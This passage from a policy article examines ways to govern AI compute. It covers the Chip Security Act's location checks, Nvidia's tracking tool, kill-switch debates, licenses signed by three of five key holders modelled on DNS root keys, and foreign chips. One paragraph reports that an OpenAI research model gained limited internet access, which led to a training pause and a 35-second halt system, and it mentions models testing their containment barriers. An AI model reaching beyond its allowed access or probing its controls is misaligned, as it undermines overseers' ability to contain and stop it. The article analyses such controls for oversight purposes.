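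The June version is also weaker than the March one on reporting. The March text required Commerce to make companies report when a check could not confirm that a chip was in an allowed place, but under the June text Commerce "may" do so. If companies did not have to report failed checks, the checks would mostly help honest companies manage their inventory.

The requirements also apply only to chips outside the United States. They would help enforce export controls, but a regulator could not use them to find out how many chips an American developer had in Texas.

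### Is chip tracking ready, and would it need a kill switch?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him that tracking was feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes him describing the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer the magazine's questions, so Foster's word is the only evidence for the conversation.

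Nvidia itself has since done much to answer the objection. It will require neoclouds, but only those outside the United States, to use Fleet Intelligence, free software it announced in December 2025 (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also appointed a compliance chief who will report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

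The trial is still small. The chips covered so far equal less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no date for the requirement to begin. The tool also runs at companies that agreed to install it. The trial has not yet shown whether the tool would catch a smuggler trying to defeat it, so that part of the association's objection remains unanswered.

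Nvidia has objected most strongly to a different device, a permanent kill switch in every chip. In August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible hidden access to its chips, its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that such a switch would be a single point of failure, because hackers or a hostile government could find it and use it too. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The Clipper chip had built-in access for investigators, and researchers found flaws in it.

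The argument is sound against a switch that one party controls, since a stolen code could stop chips at every cloud company on the same day. It is weak against pings, which measure a delay and cannot stop a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the act explicitly forbids kill switches. This is an overstatement. Under the June version, the act may not be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, but the same passage leaves Commerce's other export powers untouched, and no clause prevents Nvidia from building one voluntarily.

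Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips, and somebody would have to verify the license before a chip could connect. That would turn a tracking system into one that could also block chips, and it would matter a great deal who issued the licenses.

### Licenses that several parties must sign

A chip could require a digital license that expires after a set time. Only the holder of a secret key could sign a valid license, and the chip would check the signature. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid license slows to 1 percent of its normal speed. If one government held the key, it could switch off everyone's chips, including those of its critics. If each of five parties had to sign, any one of them could do the same by refusing.

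Cryptographers have a solution between these extremes. They can divide a key among five holders so that any three can sign together and any two cannot. If each holder is independently unavailable 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least three are missing is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 percent, which is ten hours a year. The same sum gives the chance of a wrongful license if each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of being bribed, hacked or coerced into signing one. The table compares four rules on these illustrative figures.

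| Signatures needed | No license available | Wrongful license possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 holder, who must sign | 5% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

When a license requires three of five key holders, no single holder can grant or block one, but any three acting together can do either. The choice of holders therefore matters as much as the number. If three were agencies of one government, or companies subject to its courts, that government would control the key alone. Users have to trust that no three holders will collude, and the holders have to trust the chip designer, who could build in a way to run chips without a license.

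How long a license lasts also matters. If a license is good for 30 days and holders start renewing it ten days early, nobody is harmed when the holders are unavailable for ten hours. But a decision to stop a developer could then take up to 30 days to take effect, and a 100-megawatt data center can perform 6 × 10^25 operations in that time. Licenses that lasted an hour would allow a quick stop, but every chip would shut down whenever the holders or their network were unavailable for more than an hour.

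The internet already uses a divided key to authenticate the list at the top of its address system. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California, looks after the list and keeps copies of this master key in secure rooms in California and Virginia. Each room has seven outside volunteers, from several countries, and at least three must normally take part before anyone can use the key. They meet about four times a year to approve signatures for the months ahead.

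In February 2020 ICANN postponed a key-signing ceremony because a safe would not open, and a locksmith had to drill into it. The volunteers taking part were independent of one another, but they all needed that safe. That April, with travel restricted by the pandemic, ICANN prepared nine months of signatures in one session instead of the usual three months. Long validity prevented trouble then, but it would make an AI license slow to revoke.

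No one has built the AI equivalent, in which several parties would approve each large training run. Ansari rates such proposals as speculative for that reason, and because nobody has settled who the signatories would be or what happens when one does not respond. The simpler off-switch also needs years of research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to replace old ones.

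### Many sites under one command

The same address system is a tested example of many independent suppliers following a single instruction. To look up a website ending in .org, a computer may first have to ask a root name server which machines keep the .org addresses. Twelve organizations, including a Swedish company, a Japanese research group, NASA and the University of Maryland, run the root name servers under thirteen names, with copies on well over a thousand machines around the world. The operators choose their own hardware, software and sites, but they all give out the same signed list, so anyone can check that nobody has altered it.

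The arrangement has survived serious attacks. In October 2002 attackers flooded all thirteen servers with traffic for about an hour, and nine were badly affected. Few people noticed, because the others kept answering and most computers store earlier answers for up to two days.

Having different operators does not protect against an error in what they all distribute. In July 1997 an employee at Network Solutions, the company that then managed the .com and .net addresses, released faulty address lists despite an automatic warning. The servers passed on the bad lists, and many websites were unreachable for hours. A central safety instruction to AI data centers would carry the same risk, so it would need to be tested before release and easy to reverse.

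Whoever controls the list also has power, and the US government kept the right to approve changes to it until 2016. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russian addresses from the system. ICANN refused, saying it had no role in sanctions and had to stay neutral. Users of the root servers therefore have to trust ICANN's restraint, and so far they have had good reason to. An AI safety authority, however, would be expected to use its power, since it would exist partly to refuse people.

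OpenAI has centralized control of its own work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers.

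A 35-second halt is fast compared with the month a licensing system might take. Copying a terabyte of model weights in 35 seconds would require a connection of about 230 gigabits a second. But stopping a model's output does not necessarily stop a program the model has already started, so the limit on internet access matters as much as the speed of the halt.

A developer can use a system like this at every cloud it rents from, because the developer controls the software that runs its jobs there. The cloud providers do not have to agree with one another, or even know why a job stopped. Their clouds still fail independently, but the command system becomes a new single point of failure. An intruder could use it to stop all of the company's research, or disable it and leave a dangerous job running.

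Everyone outside OpenAI has to trust that the company will give the order. A regulator could be given the right to call unannounced drills and time them, or to issue a halt order that the developer must pass on. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide because of one government letter, so developers can evidently carry out such an order quickly. OpenAI's system cannot stop stolen weights or another developer's models.

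### Chips made outside the system

Developers can avoid location checks and licenses by using chips without them. Huawei is already the main alternative, but Epoch AI puts its 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, so a system that covered every new American-designed chip would cover most of the world's new AI computing power. It would miss chips already sold, which keep working for years, unless software could extend it to them.

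Alternative suppliers have time to grow before off-switches become widespread. If chip companies had begun work when Ansari's survey appeared in April 2026, off-switches would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034, according to an estimate the survey cites. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's yearly output will be more than ten times its current level by 2030. Software-only location checks could arrive much sooner, while the share of chips they exclude is still small. They would be more useful if China adopted a compatible system, but Beijing's suspicion of hidden controls in American chips makes that unlikely without an agreement between the two governments.

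The June version of the Chip Security Act accounts for this competition. Commerce would have to compare foreign chips with American ones every year. It could waive any of the requirements if it found that they burdened American companies too heavily, that its other powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the system, and that continuing the checks was inconsistent with national security. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the waiver. Huawei's sales abroad would therefore strengthen Nvidia's case for removing the checks from its own chips.
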